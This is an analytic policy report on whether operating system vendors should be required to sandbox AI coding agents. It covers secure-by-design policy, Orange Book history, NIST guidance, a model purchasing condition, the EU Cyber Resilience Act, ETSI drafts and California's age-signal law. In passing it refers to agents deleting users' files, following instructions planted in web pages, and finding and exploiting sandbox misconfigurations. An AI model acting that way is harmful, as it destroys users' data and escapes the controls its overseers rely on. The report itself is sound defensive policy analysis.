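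Content Security Policy (CSP) shows that adopting a confinement method before testing it widely can do lasting damage. Early versions of CSP relied on lists of trusted domains, and more than a million hosts had adopted it before anyone measured how badly the lists worked. W3C could revise the standard and browser makers could update their software, but neither could rewrite the sites' policies. If agent developers spend the next few years writing lists of permitted addresses, many of those lists will still be in use long after somebody finds a better method.

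Supporters of an early standard can reply that it should specify outcomes and leave the mechanism open. A test that checks whether a confined program can write outside its folder works for both a restricted process and a virtual machine, and it would still have applied after MXC's wording changed. During the preview, Microsoft also kept experimental features in a separate development version of MXC's format, which is one way to develop new ideas without breaking policies that already work.

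The reply is convincing for files and network connections, where the expected behavior is easy to specify and check. It is less convincing for the strength of confinement, because a restricted process and a virtual machine could both pass every test and still differ in how hard they are to escape. The tests also have to measure the right outcome. A browser could pass every CSP test by enforcing a site's policy perfectly, but the site's customers would still be exposed if the policy allowed the attacker's script.

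For agents, that means testing the product as shipped as well as the underlying sandbox. A tester could install an agent on a new computer, accept the default settings, have the agent run a command that deletes the user's personal folder, and check which files remain. Vendors could take this test without changing their policy formats, and a product whose sandbox is off by default would fail it.

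## Secure-by-design policy and government purchasing

In April 2023 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, joined the NSA, the FBI and agencies from six other countries in asking software makers to ship products that are safe as delivered, an approach they called secure by design. The agencies wanted makers to take on the burden of security that had fallen mostly on customers, who had to change risky settings, install patches and pay extra for basic protections. They suggested that makers replace "hardening guides", which list the protections a customer should switch on, with "loosening guides", which explain the risk of switching each one off.

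By that standard, a coding agent that runs unconfined until its user finds the sandbox setting has the wrong default. But the principle doesn't specify which company is responsible for the default. OpenAI and Microsoft both make software, and each could argue that the other should confine an agent running on Windows.

### A pledge without penalties

In May 2024, 68 companies, including Microsoft and Google, signed a pledge to work towards technology that CISA called "safe and secure right out of the box". The Record's *These major software firms took CISA’s secure-by-design pledge* lists its seven goals: expand the use of multi-factor login, eliminate default passwords, eliminate whole categories of flaws, get more customers to install patches, publish a policy for receiving reports of flaws, describe flaws in more detail, and give customers more information about intrusions. None of these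 goals limits what one program can do to a user's files. The pledge was also aimed at makers of business software, so it did not focus on home users' laptops.

After six months, signatories told The Record that they had made significant improvements. The companies chose their own evidence, and CISA lists their reports with a disclaimer that it does not endorse the companies or their products (*CISA's Secure by Design Progress Reports*). Jack Cable, a CISA official, told The Record that companies had promised to show measurable progress within a year of signing, but that the agency would not remove those that fell behind. ITPro's *Nearly 70 software vendors sign up to CISA’s cyber resilience program* pointed out that the goals were not legally binding and that CISA could do little if a company picked only the goals it liked.

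The pledge kept growing anyway. *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal*, a blog post by the security company Bright Defense, counts 367 signatories by 2026 and suggests that buyers ask each one what it changed after signing. But CISA has lost about a third of its staff (DiMolfetta (2026), *House Democrats want answers on what CISA lost in workforce cuts*), and in October it began a yearlong review of what it can still do (DiMolfetta (2026), *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord, who led the secure-by-design work, have left, and in November they started their own software safety organisation (DiMolfetta (2026), *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*). If CISA wanted to add agent confinement to the pledge, it would have fewer people to negotiate the wording and check the results.

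### The Orange Book

Besides asking vendors to make their software secure, a government can refuse to buy software that isn't. The US Defense Department tried this with operating systems after 1983, when it published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book.

Anderson's panel had expected the government to commission secure computers to its own specification. By the late 1970s Stephen Walker, a Pentagon official, instead wanted manufacturers to build security into what they sold to everyone, "as part of their normal product", and a government centre to grade the results. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) describes the bureaucratic fight that put the centre inside the NSA. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) is a participant's account. Lipner reviewed the Orange Book in draft, then managed a high-security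 project at the computer maker DEC and later worked at Microsoft, so he saw evaluation mostly from the manufacturer's side.

The Orange Book had seven classes. The counts in this table add up the yearly figures that Lipner gives.

| Class | What it added | Evaluations completed, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| D | Minimal protection or none | – |
| C1 | Users can control who opens their files | 1 |
| C2 | Individual logins, a log of security events, no access to leftover data | 32 |
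| B1 | Labels such as "secret", which the system enforces whatever users want | 28 |
| B2 | A documented formal model of the security rules | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the specification fits the model | 5 |
| A1 | Mathematical proof that it does | 4 |

Under C2, the owner of a file could share it with anybody. From B1 up, the system also had to stop a program that handled secret data from writing it where someone without clearance could read it, which is part of Lampson's confinement problem. The designers saw C2 as a starting point and expected manufacturers to move to higher levels quickly.

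Disputes began with the first results. IBM expected a C2 grade for RACF, a product that added access controls to its mainframes, but got C1. Lipner recalls that people blamed the lack of a feature to keep data from deleted files out of new ones. IBM's engineers thought the feature would slow the machine too much, but a rival product had it and received C2.

Manufacturers and evaluators also disagreed about wording. C2 required control over access to "named objects", and they argued about whether a channel between two running programs was one. Evaluators came to insist on detailed design documents even for C2, where the book required very little. Manufacturers hired people to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but did nothing to guide the programmers. By 1990, seven years after the book was published, the centre had completed just 12 evaluations at C2, and only two general-purpose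 operating systems had reached B2 or above.

### C2 by '92

The government then tried to create demand. NTISSC's *National Policy on Controlled Access Protection* (1987), issued by a federal security committee, gave agencies and their contractors five years to bring any shared system up to C2 if some of its users were not entitled to see everything on it. The policy became known as "C2 by '92".

It also let each agency decide for itself whether to exempt a system from C2. The agency's approving official could grant an exception where C2 would cost too much, be technically unsound or delay the agency's work, but had to put the reasons and an alternative in writing.

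The Department of Defense's *Security Requirements for Automated Information Systems* (1988) set the same deadline but added more ways around it. Offices could substitute other safeguards, such as physical controls. The directive also exempted personal computers that were technically unable to support the required controls, as long as everyone who used such a machine was cleared for everything on it. Most office PCs of the time probably couldn't support the controls. The exemption was reasonable because these machines lacked the necessary hardware, but it left out the kind of computer that was about to become dominant.

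The centre had completed only 30 of the 76 evaluations in Lipner's figures by the end of 1992. It completed 17 in 1994, its busiest year. Many of the 76 were repeat evaluations of new versions, so the number of different products was smaller. Lipner still thinks the policy achieved its modest aims. Most manufacturers submitted their standard operating systems for C2 evaluation, and agencies then had trouble buying a commercial system that had not been through one.

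Nothing similar happened in the higher classes. DEC conceived a secure system for its VAX computers in 1981 and started full outside tests in late 1989. By then the hardware was slow and expensive compared with DEC's newer models, and customers were moving from shared machines to workstations. Lipner cancelled the system because he didn't think enough people would buy it. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 copies of the original SCOMP, the first system to reach A1. One of MacKenzie and Pottinger's interviewees remembered agencies issuing tenders with strong security requirements that were later "waived, watered down". Slow evaluation made secure products late and costly, so buyers chose newer products, and the shrinking market made the secure ones even more expensive.

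A grade could also apply to a configuration that hardly anyone used. In 1996 Windows NT had a C2 rating, but only for a machine with no network connection and a disabled floppy drive. Schaefer confirms in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the classes were explicitly meant for standalone systems.

### What survived in ordinary computers

Individual logins, file permissions and security logs are now normal in commercial operating systems. Lipner considers it an open question whether manufacturers would have added them without the Orange Book. Home users waited longest for them. Microsoft didn't release a home version of Windows built on NT until 2001, and that version made most users administrators by default, which removed much of the protection.

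The more important limit for agents is that C2 separates users only from one another. An agent that runs under its user's account and deletes that user's files passes every C2 check, because the user is entitled to delete them. Even if the government had enforced the 1992 deadline perfectly, programs would still have run with ambient authority.

Lipner counts the mandatory access controls required by the Orange Book's B classes among the "blind alleys" that it led researchers into. Commercial customers didn't want them, and an experiment with military email showed that a system built on them was almost unusable. His judgment seems too harsh. SELinux, which came out of NSA research, enforces rules that a file's owner cannot waive, and Android has used it for years to isolate apps from one another. Mandatory controls did poorly at protecting secret documents but became useful for confining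 programs, which is closer to what an agent needs.

An international evaluation scheme called the Common Criteria replaced the Orange Book in the late 1990s and at first still required extensive design documents. Independent researchers then began finding flaws in commercial products, and evaluated products did no better than others. The participating governments eventually replaced the detailed examinations with narrow lists of features and tests for each. In 2014 the scheme's US branch announced that broad evaluation of operating systems was not worth its cost.

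### The attestation that became optional

The next attempt relied on software makers' promises instead of examinations. In 2020 attackers hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, whose network software many agencies used. OMB, the White House office that oversees how agencies are run, responded in 2022 by telling agencies to use software only if its maker attested to secure development practices, such as protecting the computers it builds its products on. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* describes the resulting attestation form as a standard way to assess the government's suppliers.

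OMB reversed this on 23 January 2026. *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), the memorandum now in force, rescinds the 2022 policy and a companion to it, which OMB criticises for "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes". Each agency head is responsible for the security of what runs on the agency's network. Agencies must keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware and write their own assurance policies. They may still use the form, and their contracts may require a list of a product's components on request.

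Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) calls the new approach "ad hoc" and predicts more uncertainty for suppliers. The SC Media commentary *The Trump administration's recent OMB memo walks back important secure-by-design concepts* finds it odd that OMB abolished the requirement but still recommends the materials written for it. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) makes the same point more calmly and notes that the materials are now "discretionary resources".

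OMB's complaint about paperwork has some precedent in what manufacturers spent on documents for Orange Book evaluators. But OMB gives no figures showing that the attestations failed, and the government-wide form had been in use for less than two years. The reversal also removed the main advantage of central purchasing rules, which is that a supplier meets one government-wide requirement instead of a different one for each agency.

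The form would have made little difference for agents. It covered how a company develops software, and a company can follow every recommended practice and still build an operating system that lets an agent delete a user's photographs.

### NIST's work on agents

NIST, the US standards institute, has done most of the federal work on agent security. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) began in February to support standards led by industry, encourage open protocols and fund research on how agents prove their identity. Its guidelines are voluntary. In January, NIST had separately requested information on topics including threats peculiar to agents, human oversight and access controls, secure development, and logging, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Pillsbury expects NIST's work to influence purchasing requirements eventually, as NIST's earlier frameworks did.

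The most relevant product would be a set of control overlays, each of which adapts NIST's catalogue of security controls for federal systems to one kind of system. In August 2025, NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* announced plans for overlays, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. Fourteen months later, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed both as proposed, and the only outline available for download was for predictive AI. The wording of the new title follows an executive order of 29 September 2026 that told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so it doesn't imply that the overlays will cover only very advanced systems.

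More detailed joint guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), was published in October. It recommends limiting an agent's access to what its task needs, restricting its network connections to a strict list where possible and sending permitted traffic through a monitored gateway. It also advises organisations to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in a sandbox's configuration. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the government's most detailed guidance on securing the sandboxes used in AI tests.

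It is voluntary, and the three agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they add that it may also apply to organisations that deploy them. Their definition of a "control incident" excludes actions caused by prompt injection, on the grounds that an attacker instructed the agent. If an office worker's agent follows instructions that an attacker planted in a web page, that would count as an ordinary security incident under these terms.

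NIST has since published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which continues the identity work. In November it released a draft catalogue of attacks on agents and ways to reduce them, with comments open until 18 December (NIST, 2026). The draft is for those who design, develop, deploy, evaluate and govern agent systems.

None of this work appears to call for operating system vendors to provide isolation. An agency that follows the October advice has to find a sandbox that can enforce a strict list of network addresses. If Windows or macOS makes that difficult, the agency has to solve the problem itself. The advice may create demand for better sandboxes, but only if agencies require them in their contracts.

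### A model purchasing condition

An agency could do so now, because OMB lets each agency write its own terms. A condition for buying laptops and their operating systems might read as follows.

1. **Mechanism.** The operating system shall let an administrator limit the files, network addresses and other programs that a named agent can reach. The limits shall also bind everything the agent starts, and the agent shall be unable to change them.
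2. **Access for developers.** The supplier shall document the mechanism, offer it to every agent developer on the same terms and give 12 months' notice of any change that would break existing policies.
3. **Starting limits.** On computers delivered to the agency, a named agent shall start with one working folder and no network access beyond the addresses the agency lists. If the system cannot enforce part of a policy, the agent shall not start.
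4. **Records.** The system shall log each refused action where the agent cannot alter the log.
5. **Repair.** The supplier shall treat any way out of the limits as a vulnerability and repair it within 30 days of confirming it.
6. **Proof.** The agency shall run a published set of tests on a computer as delivered, and again after each major update. The supplier shall correct any failure at its own cost.
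7. **Exceptions.** An official outside the purchasing office shall approve each exception in writing. Exceptions shall expire after a year, and the agency shall publish how many it has granted.
8. **Other duties.** Compliance by the supplier shall not excuse the developer of an agent from its own obligations.

The condition covers only the agents that the agency names, which avoids the problem of recognising agents. The agency can name them because it should know what it has approved for its staff. The condition does not cover scripts that employees write themselves. The 30 days and 12 months are only starting points for negotiation.

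### Whether a buyer can check it

Most of the condition is easy to verify. A technician could probably run a basic set of tests in a day, including the deletion and proxy tests suggested for an agent standard. By comparison, the NSA's centre spent five years evaluating Blacker, a military network security system that reached A1 in 1991. Testing the computer as delivered also prevents a repeat of the Windows NT rating, because a supplier could not realistically deliver laptops that pass only when disconnected from the network.

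The strength of a sandbox is much harder to check, because a weak sandbox and a strong one could pass the same tests. The repair clause helps only after somebody finds a flaw. An agency that handles very sensitive data would have to specify a virtual machine or hire people to attack the sandbox, and most agencies would do neither.

A short list of tests also leaves things out. *Musings on a Book of Orange* describes the preset packages of requirements as both a strength and a problem, because they were well thought out but fitted some products badly. MacKenzie and Pottinger found the same trade-off. One veteran told them that simple grades were valuable because an average programme manager could use them without understanding the details. Purchasing officers are in the same position with sandboxes, so eight clauses they can apply may be more useful than a much longer list that goes unread.

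### Whether the buyer is large enough

Lipner concluded that government was not a big enough market to fundamentally change how manufacturers built their products. C2 was more successful than A1 because it required features that manufacturers could add to products they already sold to everybody.

A vendor that cares only about profit will comply if

s × R > C,

where R is its yearly profit from sales to the government, s is the share of that profit it would lose by refusing, and C is the yearly cost of complying. Suppose, with invented figures, that R is $200m and C is $30m. The vendor complies if refusing would lose it more than 15% of its government business. If agencies grant exceptions for nine purchases out of ten, it can lose at most 10%, or $20m, and it is better off refusing. This is how waivers can defeat a rule that looks strict on paper, and it is why the model condition makes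 exceptions public and temporary.

Even without exceptions, s may be small. An agency whose staff depend on Windows programs can't easily buy something else, and Microsoft knows this. OMB's decision to leave assurance to each agency weakens their position further, because one agency buying 20,000 laptops has far less influence than the whole government using the same wording. If NIST finishes an overlay, it could supply common wording without a new order from OMB.

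But C is probably much lower than the cost of reaching B2 or A1 was. Microsoft already sells Windows with most of the mechanism, so the extra work is mainly documentation, testing and prompt repairs. If that cost $5m, the threat of losing 2.5% of government profits would be enough. The condition therefore seems able to make a vendor improve an existing sandbox, but it would be a weak way to force a vendor to invent one.

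### Whether consumers benefit

Some contract clauses would also help people who have no part in government purchasing. If Apple had to document a stable way to confine command-line agents in order to sell Macs to agencies, Codex and Claude Code could use it on every Mac. Vendors normally ship a sandbox fix to all customers in the same update, because maintaining two versions of the code would cost more.

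The starting limits are different, because an agency's administrator can apply them without affecting anybody else. That makes them easy for the vendor to accept, but it also means a home user's agent would start as it does today. Home users have no administrator to name the agents or list the addresses, and they may not even get the mechanism if the vendor reserves it for its business edition, as Microsoft did when it left Windows Sandbox out of Windows Home.

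An agency could require the same mechanism in every edition the vendor sells. It could also require the same starting limits, but C would then include every complaint from a home user whose agent could no longer find a file, and the vendor might well decide to give up the government's business.

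## Product laws that already bind operating systems

A purchasing condition protects only the computers that an agency buys. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to nearly all hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network, including Windows laptops sold to families. Operating system vendors must comply fully from 11 December 2027. The Act does not require them to confine agents, but several of its provisions come close to doing so.

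### How the Cyber Resilience Act works

A manufacturer has five main jobs under the Act.

1. It assesses the product's security risks, considering both the intended purpose and any use it can reasonably foresee.
2. It designs the product to meet the "essential requirements" that those risks make relevant.
3. It shows that the product complies, a procedure called conformity assessment, and puts the CE mark on it.
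4. It repairs flaws and supplies free security updates, normally for at least five years.
5. It reports any flaw that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours.

The reporting obligation has already taken effect. Linklaters' *EU Cyber Resilience Act* gives June and September 2026 as the start dates for the first obligations, and reporting began in September.

Manufacturers of most products can do the conformity assessment themselves. Operating systems are on a list of "important" products, in class I, along with browsers and password managers. Their makers can assess themselves if they fully apply a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard cited in the EU's Official Journal. A product that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the parts of the law that the standard covers. A vendor that doesn't fully apply one generally needs an outside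 body to examine the product or the company's quality system, unless it can rely on an approved certification scheme.

A company that breaks the essential requirements can be fined up to €15m or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. With a turnover of €200bn, it could be fined up to €5bn, which is a much stronger threat than losing some government sales.

According to its recitals, the Act also prevents member states from adding their own cybersecurity requirements for products on the market, on matters it covers. France probably could not require every laptop sold there to confine agents, because that looks like a cybersecurity requirement. A French ministry could still require confinement on the laptops it buys, since the Act lets any buyer set stricter conditions for its own purposes.

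### Four requirements that come close

ETSI, one of the EU's official standards bodies, has drafted a standard for operating systems, *Essential cybersecurity requirements for operating systems* (2026). An annex to the April 2026 version reproduces the Act's requirements, four of which could conceivably cover agents.

| Requirement | Why it might require confinement | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
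| Ship with a "secure by default configuration" | An agent that starts with all its user's rights is hardly secure | The user usually installs the agent later, so it isn't part of the system as shipped |
| "ensure protection from unauthorised access by appropriate control mechanisms" | A user who asks for a spreadsheet hasn't authorised anyone to read the tax returns | The agent runs under the user's account, which may read them |
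| Protect data against changes "not authorised by the user" | Shumer did not authorise the deletion of his files | He did turn on full access |
| "reduce the impact of an incident using appropriate exploitation mitigation mechanisms" | A sandbox limits the damage when an agent goes wrong | "Exploitation" suggests an attacker using a flaw, and the July deletions had no attacker |

The requirement about changes the user hasn't authorised is the most promising one for supporters of a duty. Its effect depends on whether a user authorises a task or a program. If the user authorises a task, an agent that deletes family photographs while tidying a spreadsheet has exceeded its authority, and the operating system has failed to protect the data. But the same reasoning would put the operating system in breach over almost every desktop program, because those programs run with the same authority as the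 agent. A regulator would probably hesitate to read the Act that way without clearer wording.

Supporters can make a more modest argument from the risk assessment. By December 2027 no vendor could plausibly claim that it didn't foresee people running agents on laptops, so vendors should have to record the risk and explain how their systems deal with it. The measure they describe might be a sandbox, but it might also be a warning in the documentation.

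The Act does more for sandboxes that already exist. An escape from AppContainer is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, so Microsoft will have to repair it without delay, whereas its own policy leaves the repair to its discretion. The Act therefore comes close to requiring vendors to defend their existing confinement mechanisms as security boundaries. But it also slightly rewards offering less, because a vendor with no sandbox has no sandbox flaws to repair.

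### What the operating systems draft demands

ETSI's April draft breaks each requirement into measures a tester can check, and lists which measures each kind of device needs. The list for a personal laptop has 44 entries, mostly about memory errors, encryption, logins and updates.

Isolation in the draft mainly means that one program must not be able to read another program's memory without permission. This keeps an agent from taking a password from a browser's memory, but not from opening a file in which the user has saved the same password.

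The system must control access to files and other resources according to the identity, role, privilege level "or other attributes" of whoever makes the request, "as documented by the manufacturer". The vendor writes the rules, and the tester checks that the system follows them. The tester tries each kind of access once as someone the rules allow and once as someone they don't. The system fails if it refuses an allowed request or grants a forbidden one.

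Under ordinary desktop rules, the July deletion would count as permitted access, as it would have under the Orange Book's C2 class. A system that blocked it without changing its documented rules would fail. A vendor could improve on this by using the wording about other attributes to write a rule that treats agent-driven processes differently, and the tester would then check that rule. The draft can therefore be used to test confinement once a vendor has chosen to provide it.

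ETSI describes the group of measures called "Limit incident impact" as limiting the impact of memory bugs. One measure, for example, loads programs at unpredictable places in memory, which makes a bug harder for an attacker to use. The group is less relevant to agents than its name suggests, because none of this helps when an attacker takes over an agent with a sentence on a web page.

The draft also defines the principle of least privilege, for processes as well as users, but none of its requirements uses the term. The closest requirement restricts each program to what its privilege level permits. An agent normally runs at the same level as the user's other programs, so it meets that requirement while holding far more authority than its task needs.

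ETSI gives phones, home computers and laptops the highest of three risk scores for software changes, which is meant for systems on which people can easily install "frequently malicious software". In response, it prescribes better logins, access control, privilege separation and protection for debugging and management interfaces. It does not prescribe a separate sandbox for each app, even on phones, where Apple and Google have supplied one for years. A phone maker could apparently drop its app sandbox, document the looser rules accurately and still pass the access tests.

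The draft's assumptions also fit agents badly. One assumption is that the administrator acts in good faith. An agent that runs with administrator rights and follows planted instructions breaks that assumption, even though the human administrator has done nothing hostile.

None of the April draft's requirements mentions AI agents, and neither does the scope that ETSI gives for the August version, *Cybersecurity requirements for operating systems* (2026). The April text was unfinished, with a "TODO" in place of three measures against overload, so details may have changed by August. But adding a duty to confine every app would be a much bigger change than filling those gaps.

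### Virtual machines and containers

ETSI has a companion draft for hypervisors, the programs that run virtual machines, and for the programs that run containers. These are the stronger mechanisms for confining an agent. The April version, *Cybersecurity requirements for Virtualisation Execution Stack (VES) and Container Execution Stack (CES)* (2026), has separate clauses on isolating virtual machines, containers, networks and the controls that manage them.

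In the June version, which has the same title, ETSI states that "Any usage of AI agents is out of scope". It is unclear whether this refers to agents that help to run the virtual machines, agents working inside them, or both. The isolation clauses should still be useful for agents working inside, because a virtual machine that can confine an ordinary hostile program should also be able to confine an agent. But compliance with the standard should not be treated as evidence that a product suits agents, since its drafters excluded their use.

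The Act puts hypervisors and container software in class II, which is stricter than the class for operating systems. Their makers need an outside assessment or a security certificate even if they follow a harmonised standard. But the class depends on a product's main function, so including a hypervisor in Windows doesn't move Windows into class II. A small company that sells a virtual machine for confining agents could therefore face a stricter procedure than Microsoft would for a similar feature in its operating system.

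### How voluntary the standards are

Neither draft was a harmonised standard in November 2026. cyberresilienceact.eu's *What the 17 draft CRA product standards require* (2026), an independent guide, reported on 11 November that the EU had not yet cited any standard for the Act in the Official Journal. Public comment on all 17 ETSI drafts had closed, and they were awaiting a formal vote.

Vendors can show compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act without following ETSI's proposed standards, although Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support Cyber Resilience Act* says vendors "will have to meet" them. A vendor that doesn't follow the standard for operating systems generally has to pay for an outside assessment, so most will probably follow it once it is available. If the EU cites no such standard before December 2027, vendors won't have this way to avoid an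 outside assessment.

This makes the standard a good place to put a confinement requirement. ETSI could add a set of measures for computers that run agents, including the deletion test suggested for an agent standard. The EU would not need a new law if the measures stayed within the Act's existing requirements. The measures would probably have to wait for a later revision, since the comment periods are over. A company that does not belong to ETSI can put a comment on record only through its national standards body.

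### The agent is a product too

The Act also applies to Codex, Claude Code and other agents that people install on a computer. Their developers have to meet the same essential requirements as Microsoft and Apple. The requirement for secure defaults fits agents much better than operating systems, because an agent that ships with its sandbox off has an insecure default, while an operating system has no agent in it until somebody installs one. The agent's developer also can't claim not to know what the agent needs to reach.

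The Act may also cover the model in the data centre. Its recitals treat remote processing as part of a product if the manufacturer designed it, or had it designed, and the product could not perform one of its functions without it. When Anthropic supplies both Claude Code and the model behind it, the two seem to form one product. If a small company builds an agent on another company's model, the model is probably outside the product, because the other company designed it independently. An agent that runs entirely in the cloud, with no installed program, may fall outside the Act.

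Most agents would fall in the default class, in which developers assess their own products against general standards that standards bodies are still writing. An agent built into a browser may face the stricter rules for browsers. The European Commission can add categories to the list of important products, so it could also move coding agents into class I.

A regulator who wanted safer defaults before 2030 would probably make more progress with agent developers than with operating system vendors. But developers' sandboxes still depend on the operating system. If Apple stopped supporting the command that their Mac sandboxes use, developers would have to find another mechanism, and the requirements don't clearly oblige Apple to supply one.

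### California orders an interface

California's Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043) requires operating system vendors to build a feature that gives other companies' apps a user's age group. Vendors must collect the user's age or date of birth during account setup and let any app developer who requests it know whether the user is under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or an adult. The act became law in October 2025 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, but vendors have until July 2027 to comply for devices set up before 2027.

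The law doesn't require proof of age, so a child can type a false birth date. A vendor that makes a good-faith effort isn't liable for a wrong answer. For other violations, the attorney general can seek up to $2,500 for each affected child if the violation was negligent and up to $7,500 if it was intentional.

Linux developers struggled to see how the law applied to them. On Ubuntu's mailing list in March 2026, the contributor Aaron Rainbolt proposed a common interface that each distribution could implement in its own way. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, replied that it was reviewing the law with its lawyers and had no concrete plans for changes. MidnightBSD, a small open-source system that isn't based on Linux, changed its licence to exclude people in California from 2027. In August the legislature passed the bill that exempts open-source systems.

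For supporters of a confinement duty, the most useful part of AB 1043 is its requirement that app developers request the age signal when a user downloads and opens the app. The law therefore covers both the supply of the signal and its use, whereas a law that only required vendors to offer a sandbox would leave every agent free to ignore it. AB 1043 also shows that a legislature can name operating system providers as a group, specify what an interface must do, and leave the technical details to them.

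The engineering is much less comparable. An age signal has four possible values, and a tester can check it in a minute by creating an account and opening an app. No test that short can establish how strong a sandbox is. The age signal also doesn't restrict the app that receives it. If an app ignores a signal that the user is 12, the law can punish the developer, but it doesn't require the operating system to stop the app.

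AB 1043 doesn't need a common format either, because Apple and Microsoft can each design their own interface and a developer can support both with little work. If each system had its own interface for confinement, the same policy would again mean different things on different systems. The exemption for open-source systems would also matter more for confinement, because a missing sandbox exposes everything in the user's account, whereas a missing age signal affects how one app treats a child.

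### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on companies that build AI or use it in their work. A company that supplies a general-purpose model has to document it and explain its abilities and limits to developers who build on it. For the most powerful models, the company must also test for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties could help an agent developer learn that a model tends to issue destructive commands, but they don't limit which files the agent can open.

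*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act does not define "agent" and that its draft standards don't use the term as a category. A developer's duties therefore depend on what the agent is for. An agent that ranks job applicants is "high-risk", so its developer has to manage its risks, make sure that people can oversee and stop it, and protect it against inputs designed to mislead the model, which seem to include planted instructions. The employer that uses the agent must follow the developer's instructions, keep the agent's logs and assign trained people to supervise it.

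An agent that updates an online shop would normally not be high-risk, even though it can do more damage to a laptop than the agent that ranks job applicants. A person who uses an agent privately has none of the employer's duties. The July deletions, which involved coding agents, therefore mostly fell outside the strictest part of the Act.

For high-risk agents, *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that the developer's first task is a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. Much of that inventory could also serve as a confinement policy, because a developer who has listed every system the agent connects to can block all others. The paper also concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently meet the AI Act's requirements. A sandbox would keep the agent's access the same as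 its behaviour drifted, and the developer might notice a change from a log of refused actions, but the sandbox would not explain the drift.

Operating system vendors come under the AI Act when they supply AI themselves, as Microsoft does with Copilot Actions. The Act imposes almost no obligations on them for the operating system itself. One provision requires companies that supply tools or components for a high-risk AI system to agree in writing with its developer on the information and technical help they will provide. That might apply to MXC if a developer built it into an agent for recruiters. It probably wouldn't apply to Windows just because the agent ran on it.

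ETSI has a separate standard for AI security, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which covers generative AI. However, its drafts for operating systems and virtual machines contain no rules for an agent that uses its owner's account.

### Small companies and volunteers

In 2022 the European Commission estimated that the Cyber Resilience Act would cost companies up to €29bn in total, or about 2% of the turnover of the market it covers. It expected the Act to reduce the cost of security incidents by €180bn to €290bn a year. These estimates cover everything from routers to toys, so they can't show whether a confinement requirement would be worth its cost.

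The burden on small suppliers is heavier than the average suggests, because much of the work costs about the same whatever the size of the company. If an outside assessment and its paperwork cost €300,000 (an invented figure), a company that sells €3m of software a year would spend 10% of its sales on them, while one that sells €30bn would spend 0.001%. The maximum fine is also disproportionate for the small company, at €15m, or five times its yearly sales, although authorities have to take a company's size into account. The Act's simpler paperwork and lower assessment fees for small firms reduce this gap but don't close it.

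Open-source suppliers get more relief. The Act applies only to products supplied as part of a commercial activity, and under its recitals, open-source software that its makers don't monetise is not commercial. Volunteers can accept donations if they don't intend to make a profit. A company that charges more for technical support than it costs to provide is acting commercially, even if the software is free to download.

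California's exemption depends on the licence instead, so the two laws treat some suppliers differently.

| Supplier | EU Cyber Resilience Act | California's age law after the August 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Debian's volunteers | Outside, because nobody monetises the system | Exempt |
| Canonical, for Ubuntu | Covered, because it sells support for profit | Probably exempt |
| A small company with a closed system | Covered, with simpler paperwork | Covered |
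| Microsoft and Apple | Covered | Covered |

The European test would suit a confinement duty better because it wouldn't exempt a company like Canonical. The Act also makes assessment somewhat easier for Canonical, by letting makers of open-source software in an important category assess themselves without a harmonised standard if they publish their technical documentation. Canonical should have less to lose by publishing it, since its source code is already public.

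The Act gives a few lighter duties to foundations that support open-source software for commercial use, which it calls stewards. They must meet requirements such as having a security policy and cooperating with authorities, but they cannot be fined for breaking them. Red Hat might count as a steward for Fedora, which it sponsors but doesn't sell, although the recitals don't name any company.

The Act also suggests how to handle Linux systems, which are built from many separate projects. If Canonical ships bubblewrap with Ubuntu, Canonical has to check that it is secure and deal with its flaws, even though other people wrote it. The bubblewrap developers have no such duties if they don't make money from it. A confinement duty could likewise require the company selling the finished system to pay for repairs or write them itself. It would give no legal protection to a person who downloads Debian,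 but that person would benefit from any repairs that Canonical or Red Hat shared with the original project.

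## When the vendor that confines agents also competes with them

Premise 5 is that a duty would not do more harm than good. Besides requiring engineering and paperwork, a duty could weaken competition. Microsoft, Google and Apple have their own assistants (Copilot, Gemini and Siri), and each company controls operating systems on which rival agents run. A law requiring them to confine agents would give them a lawful reason to hold rivals back.

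A vendor could favour its own agent even if its sandbox is sound. It might initially give rival agents access to one folder and its own agent access to the whole disk, or take months to answer a rival's request for more access. It might show an alarming warning before any agent except its own runs. Competition lawyers call this self-preferencing, which means using control of a platform to favour one's own services there.

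Even a small loss of competition could matter. Let H be the harm that a duty prevents in a year, C the cost of supplying the sandboxes and connecting agents to them, and D what users lose because rival agents become worse or dearer. The duty is worth having if

H > C + D.

In the invented example with 200 agent developers, vendors' shared sandboxes prevented $300m of harm and cost $240m, so D would have to stay below $60m a year for them to be worthwhile. With 200 million users, that is 30 cents per user. A user could easily lose more than that if a rival's agent lacked one useful feature.

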